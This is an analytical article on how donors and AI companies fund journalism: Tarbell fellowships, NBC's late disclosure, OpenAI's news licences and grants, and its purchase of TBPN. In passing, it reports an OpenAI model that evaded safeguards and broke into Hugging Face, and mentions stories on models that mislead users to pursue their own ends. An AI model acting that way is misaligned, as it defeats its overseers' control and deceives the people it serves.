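Journalists, unlike evaluators such as METR, can investigate AI companies without their permission, but many newsrooms cannot afford a reporter who covers little else. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, pays for such reporters. Nearly all of its recorded income comes from donors who fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote a story about OpenAI that mentioned one of those donors, and NBC disclosed the connection only after OpenAI complained.

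### How the fellowship works

The Tarbell Fellowship lasts a year. Applicants take a work test and interview with Tarbell before they meet any newsroom, according to the timetable in Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Fellows spend the summer on a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. They work in a newsroom from September to May.

Tarbell pays most fellows $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and city, and the most senior up to $135,000. The host newsroom's own editors supervise them. Hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and CBS News. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* counted seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

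A newsroom can reject a candidate, but it chooses only among people Tarbell has already screened. Tarbell promises on its website to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but understanding and alignment may be hard to separate. In a 2025 fundraising appeal on Manifund, Tarbell said newsrooms don't cover transformative AI (AI that would radically reshape society) urgently enough, partly because journalists are sceptical about it. It also said few journalists had engaged deeply with the evidence of risk. An interviewer who believes this could mistake an applicant's well-informed doubts for ignorance.

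Recruitment may narrow the field even earlier. A post on an effective altruism forum, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, sought people who were "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". It also said journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which is a more natural aim for an advocate than for a reporter. Testing whether this amounts to selection by funding would require comparing the applicants Tarbell accepted with those it rejected, and only Tarbell has those records.

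### Who funds Tarbell

The Trace database, run by Manifund, records gifts to Tarbell of almost $26 million between 2022 and 2026.

| Funder | Recorded gifts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | $39,193 | 0.2% |

The largest donor's records show the stated purpose of one early grant. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* lists a $999,000 grant in September 2023 to an organisation Crosson had co-founded, partly for the fellowship and partly for the organisation's running costs. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had earlier listed the same grant as $575,000. Both pages list it under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Training good reporters could serve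 that goal, but the goal is different from improving journalism.

Trace also leaves out at least seven donors that the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Coefficient's true share may therefore be slightly below 89%. On the other hand, Trace still counts $28,650 that donors sent through Manifund and that Tarbell later returned. Tarbell returned the money in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX.

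Coefficient and Tallinn together supplied 97% of the recorded income. Both donors have links to Anthropic, so Tarbell's fellows are indirectly tied to a competitor of OpenAI as well as to the AI safety movement.

### The NBC News story

The NBC story reported that nonprofits had accused OpenAI of using subpoenas to silence its critics. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, was one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the story's author and that the institute partly funded Tarbell. NBC then "quietly appended" a note about the connection.

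NBC could have included the note from the start. The Civic Tech Field Guide dates the institute's gift to 2024, and the fellow joined NBC about a month before the story. Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, also had a suitable rule. Its *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, calls for writers to disclose the relationship whenever they report on a funder.

The institute's $150,000 gift was too small to be a likely reason for slanting a story. At the 2025 rate of up to $70,000 a fellow, it would have paid about two fellows for a year. It was 0.6% of Tarbell's income recorded in Trace, though some of that income arrived after the story. Even if Tarbell had received only $5 million by then, the gift would have been 3% of the total. But readers could not take this into account until NBC told them about the gift.

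OpenAI's complaint, as Tani describes it, was about the institute, not Anthropic, although Tarbell had received far more from donors with ties to Anthropic. A fuller note might have told readers that Tarbell's main donor manages the fortune of an early investor in an OpenAI competitor. But NBC would then need a similar note on almost every story the fellow wrote about an AI company, and readers might soon stop noticing it.

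There is no sign that the money changed the story. Tani writes that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. Other journalists also covered the accusations. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported the same month that Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the nonprofits, had accused OpenAI of intimidation. NBC failed to disclose a conflict of interest, but an NBC staff reporter might have written the same story.

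### How the two sides argued

OpenAI declined to comment to Tani, but people who, like the company, want rapid AI development said newsrooms were accepting free labour and tilting their coverage towards one ideology. Crosson replied that Tarbell never directs assignments or angles, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". That is a good answer to claims that the story was false, but it doesn't explain why NBC's readers learned about the donor so late.

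People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows, though none would speak on the record. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy "instead of inward". Coefficient's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said the funder was not involved in coverage. She used to be the executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows.

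Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, including work that was positive about AI and work that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But he advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters from an organisation "with an ideological point of view" when trust in the media was so low. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He also asked a media ethics specialist for an opinion, but the specialist declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

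### The $10 million grants programme

In 2025 Tarbell planned a $500,000 pilot programme of newsroom grants for 2026. By October 2026 it had expanded the plan to at least $10 million in grants by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, but Tarbell may give a few projects several million.

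NPR, the US public radio network, is involved in both of the first two grants. Tarbell gave $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team to cover how AI affects politics and money. It gave $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, formerly of the podcast *Hard Fork*, make in partnership with NPR. Roose said that Newton's newsletter, Platformer, had worked with Tarbell before and that Tarbell had not interfered (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Roose now benefits from Tarbell's money, so his assurance is weak evidence, though nobody has contradicted it.

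Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell maintains two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it supports. The second would stop Tarbell from telling NPR what to say about a company. Neither prevents Tarbell from choosing which subjects it funds. Its priorities for the new grants include accountability reporting on leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, incidents, China and jobs. They also include AI's "transformative potential", which could cover favorable stories. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) announced smaller grants for individual reporters in June, which covered six similar subjects but not transformative potential.

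Most editors would consider these subjects important, so any bias is more likely to be in what the list leaves out. Abu-Fadel describes one priority as how AI companies "and aligned political groups" influence American politics. Coefficient also funds people who advise Congress on AI, and who are not aligned with the companies in the same way. One test of Tarbell's independence will be whether the reporters it supports examine Coefficient's political influence as closely as OpenAI's. The Power and Influence team would be well placed to examine both.

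### Newsroom rules on donors

Some journalism organizations have written rules for handling donors. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, has a voluntary code of ethics, and NPR has an ethics handbook for its own journalists. The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN) sets standards for its members, which AJI, the publisher of the political news site NOTUS, has adopted. None of these rules binds NBC News, a commercial broadcaster, but they are a fair standard for judging what it did.

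| Rule | When NBC published the story | After NBC added the note |
|---|---|---|
| SPJ: avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest | Not met | Not met |
| SPJ: disclose conflicts that are unavoidable | Not met | Met for the Future of Life Institute |
| SPJ: deny donors favoured treatment | No sign of a breach | No sign of a breach |
| SPJ: correct mistakes promptly and explain the correction | Did not yet apply | Partly met |
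| NPR: journalists, not funders, decide what to cover | Met, by all accounts | Met, by all accounts |
| NPR: disclose ties to funders that might appear to influence coverage | Not met | Partly met |
| INN: keep editorial control of coverage that donors support | Met, by all accounts | Met, by all accounts |
| INN: give donors no right of review | No sign of a breach | No sign of a breach |

The SPJ's rule on avoiding conflicts is the strictest here. NBC could have given the story to a reporter whose salary did not come from Tarbell, so the conflict was avoidable and disclosing it could not fully satisfy the rule. But taking the fellow off the story would have been a drastic response to a gift of this size, especially if the fellow had found the story. Prompt disclosure would probably have satisfied most editors.

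NBC only partly met the rule on corrections because it added the note without saying that an earlier version had omitted the connection. Saying so would have told people who had already read the story what they had missed, and shown other newsrooms with Tarbell fellows that they needed to check for the same problem.

The SPJ also tells journalists to refuse fees and gifts that might compromise their integrity. A literal reading could rule out every fellowship with an outside sponsor, but editors more often apply the rule to money and favours from the people a journalist covers. NBC's case falls between these two readings, because the Future of Life Institute was a subject of the story and had contributed, through Tarbell, to a pool that paid the reporter.

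INN's firewall is supposed to separate decisions about coverage from every source of revenue. NBC's editors apparently kept Tarbell out of decisions about individual stories, but Tarbell had helped decide who would be at NBC to write them. INN's standards also let newsrooms set their own limits on accepting money for named subjects. AJI's policy permits donations for coverage of particular topics as long as its editors keep control. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* refers instead to gifts for general support.

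INN members name everyone who gives them $5,000 or more in a year, while Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000. The difference didn't matter for NBC's story, because the institute's gift was well above both figures and Tarbell had listed it. But NBC's readers could connect the gift to the story only if they knew that Tarbell paid the reporter, found Tarbell's website, and compared its donors with the groups in the story.

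The October 2026 grants appear to meet the rules on editorial control, since Tarbell leaves all editorial decisions to the recipients. Disclosure will depend on the recipients. Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support, but an announcement in October will do little to inform someone who watches an episode about Anthropic the following spring. *Machine Gods* is a partnership, so NPR's handbook may not cover its hosts as it covers NPR's staff. Tarbell could make disclosure a condition of every grant, at least for stories about its large donors or companies those donors have a stake in. A funder would then technically be dictating a few words of the coverage, but few editors would object.

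Public television has a stricter standard. PBS, the American public broadcaster, told producers to avoid even the perception that funders had influenced them, "whether or not their conclusions are justified", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In 2014 the New York station WNET returned an Arnold Foundation grant for a series on the cost of public pensions. John Arnold, who funded the foundation, had backed campaigns to cut those pensions. WNET said it wanted to remove any impression that the foundation's interests had affected the reporting.

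Coefficient is more like the Arnold Foundation than the Future of Life Institute is, because it is the main funder of reporting on a subject where it also tries to change policy. Under the PBS standard, a newsroom might have to refuse Tarbell's money altogether. But the standard could also give a company something close to a veto over grants for stories about it, if the company could force a newsroom to return a grant by persuading enough viewers that the grant looked bad. PBS limits this risk by counting only the opinions of "reasonable viewers", though editors would still have to decide who is reasonable.

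### What research on foundation-funded journalism has found

In *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, Scott, Bunce and Wright (2019) interviewed journalists at nonprofit outlets that cover international affairs and staff at the foundations that supported those outlets. The foundations did not try to influence the content directly, but their grants shifted the journalists' agenda toward longer stories, away from the day's main news, that might have a visible "impact". The grants also led journalists to take on more work outside reporting.

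Ferrucci and Nelson (2019) were more worried about editorial influence, and their interviews led them to compare foundations to advertisers. Both studies found that money affects which stories get written, but they differ on how often foundations influence coverage beyond that. They looked at different newsrooms, so both could be right.

Interviews can show how this happens, because a journalist can describe choosing one idea over another to suit a grant, but they are a poor way to measure how much coverage changes. Journalists have reasons to deny that donors influence them, and may not notice the influence if they have come to share a donor's interests. Neither study compared the content of funded stories with that of similar unfunded ones, so neither has figures like Cochrane's on drug trials.

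A grant-funded reporter can also change a newsroom's priorities without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose four reporters each write 50 stories a year and one of them covers AI, so 25% of the stories are about AI. If a fellow adds 50 AI stories, the share rises to 100 out of 250, or 40%. It rises further if the newsroom then lays off a reporter who covers something else. The Washington Examiner points out that NBC announced major layoffs the month after it took on its Tarbell fellow. There is no evidence that the fellow replaced anyone, but a newsroom is unlikely to cut a fellow to save money when someone else pays the salary.

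Tarbell presents increasing coverage of AI as the point of its work. In its fundraising appeal, it argued that newsrooms miss important stories about AI because they have too little money for slow investigations and too few people with technical knowledge. It wants journalists to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change, and hopes to support 10,000 stories by 2030. If newsrooms do neglect AI, a donor who pays for more coverage is correcting a bias. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review that Manifund reproduces, was less sure of the need, because he already had no trouble finding technology reporting to discuss.

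### What the fellows write about

The Washington Examiner has published the most detailed account of the fellows' work. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It did not say how many articles it read or how many covered each subject, and it did not compare them with other reporters' articles. AI safety and regulation are probably common subjects for most AI reporters. The Examiner also concedes that negative headlines attract more readers, which would give any reporter a reason to write them.

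The examples fit its argument only loosely. They include deepfakes, cheating with AI, bigotry in AI models, chatbots and eating disorders, and data centres' energy use. Critics of effective altruism usually complain that it distracts people from present-day harms like these. A donor who wanted the public to fear AI escaping human control would presumably have preferred more stories about that, though the list does include models that mislead their users while pursuing their own ends. The list suggests that fellows often write critically about AI, but not that they share their donors' particular fears.

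The Examiner also cites The Argument, a centre-left publication that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Argument later ran pieces favouring lawsuits against AI companies and praising a book that warns of human extinction. The grant was for other subjects, so this is weak evidence that the donor bought those opinions. Open Philanthropy may have supported writers whose opinions it liked.

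Praise for the fellows is also informal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund that the Tarbell journalists who had contacted him were usually better prepared and more accurate than other journalists, and asked critical questions. He knows the subject well enough to spot errors, but he wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and he wants coverage of the risks his organisation studies. Tarbell later returned the money, but until then a fellow who quoted Hobbhahn would have had the same problem as NBC on a smaller scale.

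### Comparing fellows with their colleagues

A fair test would compare each fellow with colleagues at the same outlet during the same months. This would control for differences in audience and style between outlets such as Bloomberg and Time. Assessors working blind, as in the passive-smoking study, could record the subject of every AI story by both groups, whom it quoted, and whether it presented a company favourably.

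Researchers would need to measure which subjects fellows choose separately from how they cover them. If, for example, 45% of the fellows' stories but only 30% of their colleagues' were about catastrophic risks, that would suggest an agenda effect. To test for slant, researchers would compare how fellows and their colleagues reported the same event, such as a model release or a vote on a bill. They could also check facts and later corrections, because a critical story may be the more accurate one.

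If every story were independent of the others, about 160 stories from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% in one group and 45% in the other. But stories by the same reporter would not be independent, since a reporter who specialises in military AI may write 20 on that subject alone. A single year's class has too few people for this comparison, so researchers would probably have to combine several years.

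Even a clear difference could have three causes. Tarbell might have selected people who already cared about catastrophic risks, its course might have changed their interests, or editors might have assigned them stories about those risks because of their training. Comparing the fellows' articles from before and after the course, and following finalists who did not get a place, would help separate selection from training. To see the effect of assignments, researchers would need newsrooms to record who suggested each story.

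Disclosure would be much easier to check. Anyone with a list of the fellows' articles could search them for the names of Tarbell's large donors, then count how many of the matching articles disclosed the connection when first published. Archived copies would show whether an outlet had added a note later, as NBC did.

### The Pulitzer Center's fellowships

The Pulitzer Center, another journalism nonprofit, runs a fellowship based on a different view of AI. The center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists from five continents for 2026–27. Each gets up to $25,000 for a ten-month investigation, plus training and mentors. Tarbell pays a full salary and sends most of its fellows to newsrooms in a few large cities, whereas the Pulitzer Center supports staff and freelance reporters for outlets in countries such as Malawi, Indonesia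 and Colombia.

The Pulitzer Center is also open about its opinions. It says large technology companies are "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives", and it wants more reporting on what AI already does to people. Its fellows will investigate data centres, surveillance and the AI models that governments use to make decisions. Tarbell would probably favour a proposal for a story about AI escaping human control, while the Pulitzer Center would probably favour one about a welfare agency's software. Each can leave its journalists free to reach their own conclusions and still have an agenda effect by choosing which proposals to fund.

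This year, for the first time, every Pulitzer fellow must also carry out an "impact plan" to bring the findings to affected communities and policymakers. Scott, Bunce and Wright described the same kind of pressure seven years earlier. Telling a village what a reporter has learned about a nearby data centre is useful, but a journalist who has to plan for impact from the outset may prefer stories with an obvious remedy and find it harder to publish a result that calls for no action.

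## OpenAI's payments to news organisations and its purchase of TBPN

AI companies also pay for journalism, although journalists are supposed to scrutinise them. OpenAI has pursued deals with news organisations more aggressively than other AI firms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. It pays to license publishers' articles, gives grants and free use of its products, and in April 2026 bought TBPN, a technology talk show. The influence OpenAI could gain from each payment depends largely on what it could later take away.

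### Licences, grants, credits and ownership

A licence lets an AI company use a publisher's articles, for example to answer users' questions with summaries and links. The publisher earns money from work it has already done, and the contract often fixes the price for several years. An AI company that dislikes a story can't easily stop paying before the contract ends, but it can refuse to renew.

A grant often pays for something new, such as extra reporters, who may lose their jobs when it ends. Credits let a newsroom use a company's products for free, and are hard to give up once staff have built tools on those products. An owner has the most power, because it sets the budget and can dismiss people.

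OpenAI often gives news organisations more than one kind of support. Its agreement with Axios, a news company, covers both the use of Axios articles and money for new local newsrooms. It gives cash and credits for its products to the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that supports local news, and to the Lenfest Institute, which places AI engineers in newsrooms. OpenAI has also given subscriptions to graduate students and faculty at the journalism schools of Northwestern University and the City University of New York.

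| Date | Recipient | Cash | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Axios, for four local newsrooms | Undisclosed | AI tools |
| July 2026 | American Journalism Project | $5 million over two years | $3 million in credits, and access to ChatGPT Enterprise |
| September 2026 | Two journalism schools | None announced | More than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions |
| September 2026 | Lenfest Institute | $5 million | $5 million in credits |

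The American Journalism Project and Lenfest pass OpenAI's support on to newsrooms. This gives the newsrooms some protection, because OpenAI would have to persuade the nonprofit to cut off a newspaper to punish it for a story. But both nonprofits rely heavily on OpenAI for this work. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Microsoft matched OpenAI's first contribution to the fellowships in 2024, but that OpenAI alone is paying for the new round. All 11 newsrooms in the programme may apply again, and Lenfest expects to accept no more than half of them.

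The credits pay for fairly ordinary work. The Philadelphia Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about 5 cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. Matt Boggie, its chief technology and product officer, said he would much rather spend credits on this than the newspaper's own money. A large newspaper could afford that bill but would find it harder to replace its Lenfest fellow, the engineer. The fellow was the first full-time AI employee in every participating newsroom.

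Recipients also have a reason to speak well of the product. The American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) reports that four newsrooms saw a 30% rise in end-of-year donations after using AI in their fundraising, and quotes a newsletter editor who says he easily built a translation process with ChatGPT. The announcement gives no figures for similar newsrooms that raised money without AI. OpenAI has committed $10 million in cash to this programme since 2023. The only other funder it names has given $1.6 million, so about 86% of the two funders' money comes from OpenAI.

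Tom Rubin, OpenAI's head of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the company sees these partnerships as part of its mission, not as a commercial necessity. They could still be good for business, since a journalist who learns to use AI on a free ChatGPT account may later ask an employer to buy one. OpenAI (2026) also lists a 2023 grant that helped launch an ethics and journalism initiative at New York University. The initiative studies AI among other subjects, so the company was helping to pay for research on how journalists should use products like its own.

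### Axios's newsrooms and its disclosure note

Axios's agreement was the first in which OpenAI directly funded newsrooms, according to Nieman Lab. OpenAI is paying for three years of local coverage in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, called the sum "significant" but did not disclose it. Nine months earlier, he had criticised the "welfare-state mentality" of media companies that begged OpenAI and Google for money, but added that AI companies probably should pay for the articles they train on.

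VandeHei said that nothing Axios does depends on OpenAI. That fairly described its 30 other local newsrooms, but not the four that OpenAI was paying to open. He expected a local newsroom to take about three years to approach profitability, which is also how long the funding lasts. Axios plans to keep all four open if OpenAI stops paying. If any are still losing money when the funding ends, managers will have a reason to want the agreement renewed.

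Reporters in Boulder probably write little about OpenAI. Any pressure would more likely fall on Axios's national technology reporters and come from managers worried about a colleague's budget. In 2016, New America's chief executive similarly warned Barry Lynn that he was endangering other programmes' funding.

When Axios reported OpenAI's renewed support for the American Journalism Project, it disclosed that OpenAI can use part of Axios's archive, helps fund Axios's expansion into several cities and provides it with some AI tools. The note ends, "Axios has editorial independence." This is better than many disclosures because it lists three separate benefits and appears on a story about a grant to another organisation.

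The note leaves out the amount, the share of Axios's revenue it represents and the date the funding ends. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI provides 0.5% or 10% of Axios's revenue, or whether the two companies are about to negotiate a renewal. Axios may have promised to keep the amount confidential, but it could probably give a range. The note's assurance of independence would mean more if Axios explained how it separates the people who deal with OpenAI from the people who edit stories about it.

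A disclosure note also has to appear consistently. *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, which Axios published in April 2026 while OpenAI was funding Axios newsrooms, appears not to have one. The article does scrutinise OpenAI, questioning whether competitors will still agree to appear on the show. But it is about whether a news outlet can stay independent while taking OpenAI's money, so its readers had a particular reason to know that Axios was taking some too.

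### Publishers that sue

By December 2025 nearly 20 media groups had signed licences with OpenAI, while other publishers, including the New York Times, The Intercept and Ziff Davis, were suing it for copyright infringement. Nine regional newspapers had just filed a case against OpenAI and Microsoft seeking more than $10 billion. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tracks both the deals and the lawsuits, and introduced its tracker in Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025).

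A publisher that is suing OpenAI also has a financial interest, because it gains if OpenAI loses. This interest is clearest in stories about copyright, where a newspaper may be reporting on its own lawyers' arguments. It's weaker in stories about safety testing, because a court won't award higher damages for an unsafe model, although bad publicity might make OpenAI more willing to settle.

Some publishers are suing one AI company while licensing their articles to another. The New York Times is suing OpenAI but licenses its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Most news organisations do neither, because they can't afford a lawsuit and are too small to attract a licence.

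WIRED published the first report that OpenAI had restricted its economists' research, even though WIRED's owner, Condé Nast, had licensed its magazines to OpenAI in 2024. The New York Times published another report while it was suing OpenAI. The licence evidently didn't prevent WIRED from embarrassing OpenAI, and the lawsuit doesn't prove that the Times's anonymous sources were wrong. But this comparison covers only two published articles, so it can't show whether editors at either outlet turned down other stories.

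### What studies of advertising have found

Economists have measured advertisers' influence on news more carefully than the influence of AI licences. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz (2006) studied mutual fund recommendations in three personal-finance magazines and two national newspapers, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They tested whether each publication was more likely to recommend funds from companies that had previously bought more advertising in it.

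Reuter and Zitzewitz controlled for the characteristics of each fund and for the company's total spending on advertising, because large, successful fund companies may both advertise more and deserve more recommendations. Even so, the companies that advertised more received more recommendations in all three magazines, though not in the two newspapers. Savers put more money into recommended funds, but the bias seems to have cost them little, because the funds that the magazines would otherwise have recommended performed about as well.

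The magazines and newspapers may differ because a personal-finance magazine relies on fund companies for much of its advertising, while a national newspaper also sells space to shops, airlines and film studios. The newspapers may also have had stronger firewalls between advertising and editorial staff, and five publications are too few to separate the two explanations.

Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and colleagues (2021) studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Recalls are a good test because readers want to know about them, manufacturers would rather they went unreported, and a safety regulator records every recall, including those newspapers ignored. They found that a newspaper gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in it more regularly over the previous two years. Competition from other newspapers for readers reduced this bias, but competition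 from websites for advertising increased it.

Neither study assigned advertising at random, so something else could explain part of the pattern. For instance, a manufacturer might advertise most in newspapers whose readers are less interested in recalls. But together the studies are good evidence that money can affect what newsrooms publish, such as which funds a magazine praises or how much space a newspaper gives bad news, without anyone changing a fact.

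### Why a licence may work differently

An advertiser can usually cancel next month's spending, but a licence fee is harder to stop. Suppose a licence pays a publisher $5 million a year for three years. After two months, the publisher is still due about $14 million, whatever it prints. With two months left, it is due less than $1 million and hopes for a renewal worth another $15 million. If licences soften coverage, the effect should be strongest shortly before they expire.

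Payments that depend on use would work more like advertising. Perplexity, an AI search company, has set aside $42.5 million for publishers and pays them according to how often its products use their work. Microsoft plans a similar market. Under such deals, the AI company's software determines whose articles appear, so a publisher's income could fall after it runs a critical story. The publisher would struggle to tell whether the company was punishing it or had made a routine software update.

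A publisher also has more power over an AI company than over an advertiser. OpenAI wants the publisher's articles, and a publisher that loses its licensing deal may sue. A carmaker that buys advertisements doesn't need anything that only one newspaper can supply. But a newspaper that loses one advertiser can look for others, while few AI companies are buying licences. Licensed publishers may also have an interest in the whole industry's success, because if AI spending collapsed, nobody would be left to renew their contracts.

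Researchers could test whether the licences affect coverage by tracking, over time, how OpenAI is covered by three groups of outlets: those with licences, those suing it, and those with no tie. Comparing the groups at a single point would be less reliable because they would differ in other ways. A publisher that sues, for example, may have disliked the company already. Suppose critical stories fell from 40% to 30% of OpenAI coverage at licensed outlets after they signed, and from 40% to 36% at unconnected outlets over the same period. The estimated effect of the licences would be the difference between the two falls, or 6 percentage points.

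Researchers could also check coverage of other AI companies. If the licensed outlets also became kinder to Anthropic, which hadn't paid them, the change probably had a more general cause. As in the passive-smoking study, the people classifying the stories shouldn't know which outlet published them. Researchers would also have to remove articles reprinted from news agencies, because the Associated Press has an agreement with OpenAI and newspapers without one publish AP stories every day.

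Researchers could start with events that every outlet had reason to report, as the study of carmakers did with recalls. One example is OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Researchers could compare how quickly and prominently each outlet reported this, and whom it quoted.

### The purchase of TBPN

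TBPN, short for Technology Business Programming Network, began as a podcast in October 2024 and now broadcasts live for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, came from technology start-ups, not journalism. They interview executives, trade industry gossip and bang a giant gong when a company raises money. The audience is small but influential. The Wall Street Journal put it at about 70,000 viewers an episode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*.

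OpenAI announced on 2 April 2026 that it had bought TBPN. The companies didn't disclose the price, but *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions* (Shontell, 2026) cites a report that it was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. TBPN had revenue of about $5 million in 2025, so a price of $200 million would be 40 times that. Forecasts of its 2026 revenue ranged from $15 million to more than $30 million. OpenAI evidently didn't buy TBPN for this income, because it decided to close the show's advertising business.

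OpenAI (2026) announced that TBPN would run its own programming, choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. Fidji Simo, then the company's head of applications, wrote that the agreement explicitly protected this independence. In the same message, she wrote that she wanted to use the team's talent for communications and marketing "outside of the show", and that TBPN would join OpenAI's strategy department and report to Chris Lehane.

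Lehane's title was chief global affairs officer, though some reports called him OpenAI's communications chief. He reportedly sidelined several of OpenAI's economic studies. Malik (2026) argues in *Why OpenAI bought TBPN* that nobody would put an independent news outlet under a political operative, and that inventing a phrase such as "Editorial Independence Covenant" for the promise of independence makes it less convincing.

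The Decoder argues that the promise of independence contradicts itself, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff. By that reasoning, no outlet with an owner could be independent. Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post and Marc Benioff owns Time, and both publications have reported critically on technology companies. The more unusual problem at TBPN is that the hosts may help OpenAI plan how to present a new model and then discuss the launch on air, which would mean reviewing their own work.

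Lehane gave a practical argument for leaving the show alone. In Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026), he said that the more people recognise it as independent, "the more effective it's going to be". Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, similarly warned in Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) that audiences might take a company mouthpiece less seriously. This gives OpenAI a reason to allow some criticism. But the incentive only discourages changes that viewers would notice, such as Coogan suddenly praising every OpenAI product. They would not notice if he decided against inviting a guest who planned to attack the company.

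Coogan told viewers that the hosts can say whatever they want because they are live and don't have to clear anything with anyone. A live broadcast makes it hard for an owner to review remarks in advance, but it doesn't prevent hosts from censoring themselves, or the owner from deleting a recording or dismissing a host afterwards.

Ending the advertising business may also have made TBPN less independent, because OpenAI now supplies all its money. Before the sale, the show was profitable and had no outside investors, so its hosts could have lost any one sponsor and carried on. Sponsors may still have influenced the show, as the studies of magazines and newspapers suggest.

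### TBPN since the sale

TBPN was friendly to technology companies long before OpenAI bought it. Elizabeth Spiers, a media strategist who co-founded the website Gawker, told Michigan Public that the hosts generally think what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society. Coogan has known Sam Altman for about 13 years, and Altman invested in his first company. If OpenAI chose the show for its outlook, this is selection by funding, and comparing episodes from before and after the sale might show little change. The money could still matter by helping a sympathetic programme reach more people. Lehane told Semafor that reaching more people was a big part of the plan.

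There are no public reports of OpenAI interfering with an episode. In December 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* said that the hosts' analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and called this "hardly surprising" given that OpenAI owns the show. Its main example is Hays's response to the Hugging Face break-in, an obvious test of the show's independence because the model was OpenAI's. Hays said, "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the ..."

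One remark from hundreds of hours of broadcasting is weak evidence of bias. Hays might well have said the same thing if he had never sold the show, since the same article describes similar attitudes on programmes that OpenAI doesn't own. Dwarkesh Patel, a popular podcaster, was more interested in the technical details of the break-in than in the public alarm. The venture capitalists who host *All-In* discussed whether an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety was part of a plot against the industry.

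OpenAI has used TBPN in its outreach. OpenAI Academy's *On the air with AI* (2026), posted seven weeks after the purchase, takes viewers behind the scenes at the show. One of the speakers leads OpenAI's efforts to persuade news organisations to adopt its products. Using TBPN this way fits Simo's plan to have the team work outside the programme too. It presents TBPN as a model to other newsrooms while OpenAI is trying to win them as customers, though it doesn't breach the promise about editorial decisions.

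The hosts put their broadcasts online, so anyone could test the show's independence more thoroughly by counting how often executives from Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared in the year before the sale and the year after it. They could also compare how long the hosts spent on OpenAI's failures and on similar failures at other companies. If competitors appeared less often, viewers would hear less from them, but this wouldn't prove that the hosts had stopped inviting them, since an Anthropic executive may not want to help a show that OpenAI owns.

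### What happened at CoinDesk

CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, shows how much editorial independence can depend on the owner. In November 2022 it reported that a trading firm closely tied to the FTX exchange had a surprisingly weak balance sheet. The story helped bring down FTX, and the collapse badly damaged another business owned by CoinDesk's parent company at the time, Digital Currency Group. The story stayed online despite costing the parent company a great deal of money.

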